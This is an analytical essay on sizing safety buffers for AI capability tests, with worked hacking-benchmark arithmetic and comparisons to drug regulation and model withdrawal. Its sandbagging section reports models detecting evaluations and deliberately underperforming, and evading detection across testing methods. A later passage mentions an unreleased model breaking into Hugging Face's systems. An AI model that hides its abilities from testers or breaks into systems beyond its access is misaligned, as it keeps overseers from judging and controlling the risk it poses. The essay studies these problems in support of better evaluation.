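OpenAI regards any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what people may get a model to do. The blog ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that such tests are meant to find an upper bound. Both are right, because a score shows the least that people can already do with the model, while deciding whether to release it requires estimating the most they will be able to do before anyone can step in.

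A safety buffer is a margin between the capability measured in tests and the level at which protections become necessary. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers start protecting a model at a lower score than the one they consider dangerous, so that the model stays below the dangerous level even after people improve it.

Suppose a company decides that a model needs special protections once an attacker could use it to complete 30 per cent of a set of 100 hacking tasks. On release day, its testers give the model one attempt at each task with a small token budget, and it completes 5 per cent. This seems to leave plenty of room, but the company has to subtract several things:

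- Attackers can afford sixteen times the testers' budget, which is four doublings. If each doubling adds 3 points, a richer user would already get 12 points more.
- The company will test again in six months, and would then need a month to put protections in place. If better methods add 1 point a month, that is another 7 points.
- Five successes out of 100 is a small sample. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the true rate could be about 10 per cent, so sampling error takes up 5 points.

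The highest score that would still be safe is therefore

30 − 12 − 1 × (6 + 1) − 5 = 6 per cent.

The model scored 5, which leaves a buffer of 25 points. The required buffer is 24 points, so the company can release the model without the special protections by a margin of one point.

The next table shows how the highest safe score changes if the company tests more or less often, or if methods improve at a different speed. For simplicity, the other figures stay the same.

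| Gain from better methods | Test every 3 months | Test every 6 months | Test every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points a month | 11% | 9.5% | 6.5% |
| 1 point a month | 9% | 6% | 0% |
| 1.5 points a month | 7% | 2.5% | No score is safe |

If the company tests every three months, it can release the model at any of these rates of improvement. If it tests every six months, it can release the model only if methods improve by no more than about 1.1 points a month. If it tests once a year, it can release the model only at the slowest rate.

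The company can measure the 5 per cent and choose the threshold and test dates, but it has to forecast the monthly gain. Anyone who adopts a fixed buffer of 10 or 20 points is making the same forecast without stating it. Davidson and colleagues had no figure for this gain, but regular retests would provide one by showing how much the score has risen since the previous test.

Even with a well-measured rate of improvement, testers can forecast badly if they extend it in a straight line. Suppose that each hacking task consists of ten independent steps. A model that completes 5 per cent of the tasks then completes each step about 74 per cent of the time. If new scaffolds add 2 points a month to the success rate per step, the score for whole tasks rises from 5 to 6.5 per cent in the first month. A straight-line forecast of 1.5 points a month would have the score take more than sixteen months to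 reach 30 per cent, but it gets there in a little over seven, because the success rate for a whole task is the rate per step raised to the tenth power. Testers should forecast the success rate per step and calculate the task score from it.

In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind linked the buffer to the testing schedule. Its early-warning tests have an alert threshold, meant to flag when a model might reach a dangerous level of capability before the next round of tests. The company said it might test more often or adjust the threshold if progress made the buffer inadequate. This is the right way to think about the problem, but the framework did not specify the size of the buffer or the time between tests.

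According to Davidson and colleagues, Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10 per cent of the time, and considered a danger threshold met if the model passed at least half the tasks. Anthropic presented this as a cautious choice that allowed for a safety buffer. For an attacker who can retry freely and recognise a success, a 10 per cent chance per attempt becomes 90 per cent after 22 independent attempts, so the rule allows for many retries. It is less clear how well it allows for new methods. Testers also have to repeat each task enough times to apply the rule, because a model with a true success rate of 10 per cent has a 35 per cent chance of failing all of its first ten attempts.

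The current texts have fewer numbers. OpenAI promises "appropriate safety margins" without giving their size. Under the European code, a signatory's margin must account for improvements in capability after the assessment, but each company decides how large its margin should be.

OpenAI applied such a margin to its unreleased model Astra. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the higher of its two risk levels, in hacking. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level, meaning that "with the right tools and access" Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI was right to become cautious 25 days before it was sure. But this margin covered doubt about what Astra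 could already do in August, while a buffer for a released model also has to cover what people will learn to do with it later.

### Changes that the maker plans

The FDA used to expect manufacturers of medical software to apply again for each significant change after approval, which is one reason why most approved AI systems were locked. Since a 2022 change in the law, a manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its application. The plan covers the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test each one, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

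A company that sells software for reading retinal images might want to retrain it on pictures from a new type of camera. It would write a plan in advance that specifies which test images it will use and how many diseased eyes the new version is allowed to miss. If the new version misses more than that, the company cannot release it under the plan.

Such a plan works because the manufacturer makes the change and knows when it happens. The provider of a general-purpose model could submit a similar plan for its own updates, but it cannot describe in advance the scaffolds that other people will write. The FDA also expects the planned changes to keep a device within its intended use. Retinal software has one intended use, but people use a general-purpose model for whatever they can get it to do.

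Part of the idea could still be useful because, although a provider can't plan other people's changes, it can plan its response to them. In the example with the 30 per cent threshold, it could commit to testing any widely used new scaffold within two weeks, and to switching off the model's access to hacking tools if the score passes 15 per cent. OpenAI already does something close to this. When it accepts a model's risks, it records the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which its reasons might no longer hold. Someone publishing a much better scaffold is certainly foreseeable. If companies had to write down the score that would change their decision, a regulator could check whether they had kept to it.

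### Testers with less money than attackers

A test team may have a few weeks and a fixed budget, while thousands of users keep trying to get more out of a popular model. Suppose that one new method in 10,000 makes a model far more dangerous. A team that tries 50 methods has a 0.5 per cent chance of finding one. If users try 100,000, they should find about ten.

This weakens repeated testing less than it seems to, because testers can copy what other people have found. They also have some advantages over most attackers. The provider can give them a version of the model that doesn't refuse, and they don't have to hide what they are doing or break into a real company to see whether an attack works.

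Methods that attackers keep private are a bigger problem. If criminals typically use a new method for three months before it becomes public, the six-monthly tests in the example have to allow for ten months of progress instead of seven. The highest safe score then falls from 6 to 3 per cent, and a model that scored 5 per cent should have been protected from the start. A provider can shorten the delay by looking for unknown scaffolds in its logs, as Anthropic did with GTG-1002, and adding them to its tests.

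Repeated tests and safety buffers reduce the uncertainty about a model's reachable capability but do not remove it, because no test can cover methods that nobody has invented. Drug regulators also work with incomplete knowledge, but they seldom have to forecast how many people are trying to make a drug more harmful.

### Models that behave differently when tested

A drug acts on the body the same way whether or not the patient is in a trial. A language model may detect from its input that it is being tested and respond differently. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. In 2024 the research organisation Apollo Research found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave more wrong answers to multiplication problems after reading in a document that developers would remove its arithmetic skills if it scored highly. We can't infer from this artificial situation how often models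 underperform in ordinary safety tests.

Sandbagging would distort the calculation of a buffer. Suppose a model could complete 25 per cent of the tasks but deliberately fails four out of every five of those. Its score would be 5 per cent, as in the example. If it keeps doing this, retests will also show only a fifth of its real improvement, so a gain of 1 point a month will look like 0.2. The company would underestimate both the danger and how fast it is growing, and testing more often would not help.

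In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI proposes to address sandbagging either by using elicitation that overcomes it or by making a cautious upper estimate of what the model would have scored. Fine-tuning a model on similar tasks may bring out a hidden ability. Testers can also compare the model's test results with the provider's logs, because a model that fails a task in tests but completes similar tasks for customers warrants further investigation.

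OpenAI's scale for the risk that people lose control of a model raises a further difficulty. At the lowest of its three levels, a model may recognize that it is being tested if prompted to, and may underperform if told to. At the middle level, it can reliably avoid detection across a variety of testing methods. But a model that could do this might also go undetected by the tests meant to show that it had reached the middle level. Testers would need other evidence, perhaps from studying the model's internal workings.

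Independent testers would at least reduce the chance that a company overlooks an unwelcome result. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first outside organisations to work inside the company. They will assess its safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models (roughly, whether the models do what people intend). The arrangement includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. These assessments differ somewhat from retesting old models with new scaffolds, but testers who already have secure access to the models would be well placed to do that too.

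### Withdrawing a drug, a hosted model or a file

If a retest shows that a model has become too dangerous, the provider or regulator needs a remedy. For drugs, the mildest remedy is a new warning on the label. A public warning about a scaffold could also help attackers, so it may be better to warn the likely victims and the makers of their software first, and to publish the details after the makers have fixed the flaws.

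Regulators can also have a drug taken off the market. The decision may take a long time, as it did with terfenadine, but withdrawal is fairly effective once it happens. Pharmacies stop selling the drug, patients use up their remaining tablets, and the rest expire. When only some batches are bad, as with heparin, companies can use batch numbers to recall those and leave the others on sale.

The provider of a hosted model can act much faster and more selectively. Davidson and colleagues mention restricting particular features and limiting how often people can use a model. In the hacking example, the provider could lower the token limit, switch off the tools that the new scaffold depends on, or offer them only to security firms whose identity it has checked. If that isn't enough, it can suspend the whole model. A suspension like that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in 2026 is possible only because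 the model is hosted. The provider can also reverse any step that proves unnecessary. This makes it easier to act on uncertain evidence than with a drug, because a patient who depends on a drug may have no substitute.

A provider that can act quickly also needs a smaller buffer. If the provider in the example could restrict the model within a day of a bad test result, rather than a month, the highest safe score would rise from 6 to almost 7 per cent. Davidson and colleagues likewise say that developers may need less of a buffer if they watch how customers use a model and stop risky enhancements early.

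These measures have drawbacks. A lower token limit also hurts a hospital that uses the model to find flaws in its own network. Monitoring requires extra computation, which Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts at about 20 per cent for OpenAI's new monitoring. OpenAI introduced it after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models. OpenAI is also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

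Restricting one model also does little good if attackers can get the same help from another. OpenAI reserves the right to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It says it would do so only if this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and that it would announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. This makes some sense, since a safeguard that attackers can easily avoid by switching models mostly burdens honest users. But if several companies follow the same rule, the least careful one strongly influences the safeguards of the rest.

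Nobody can recall open weights. The developer can remove the file from its website and ask other sites to do the same, but people who have already downloaded it keep their copies, which don't get used up or expire as tablets do. A court could forbid people to use the model, but those willing to ignore the ban could continue. The developer also can't recall copies by batch number, as a drug manufacturer can, because the copies are identical and it doesn't know who has them.

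For a hosted model, the buffer has to cover the gains forecast until the company can run the next test and respond to it. An open-weight model can't be withdrawn even if a later test shows that it is dangerous, so the forecast has to hold for as long as the model remains useful to attackers. If that is three years and methods add 1 point a month, the model in the example would gain 36 points from better methods alone, which would put it above the 30 per cent threshold whatever it scored at release.

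Assuming steady growth for three years may be too pessimistic, because AISI found that many older models soon stopped benefiting from larger budgets. Davidson and colleagues suggest that researchers study whether the total gain from enhancements has a ceiling. No one has established such a ceiling for any model. If researchers could show that better methods and bigger budgets together would never add more than 18 points on these tasks, the highest safe score for an open-weight release would be 30 − 18 − 5, or 7 per cent, and the model that scored 5 per cent could be published.

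Retesting an open-weight model is still worthwhile, because defenders can use the results. If a new scaffold lets an old model find a kind of software flaw, software makers can use the same scaffold to find and fix that flaw in their own products. Biological threats are harder to counter this way, because a vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute than a software update. For biological capabilities, testing before release matters most, because the developer can't take the weights back.
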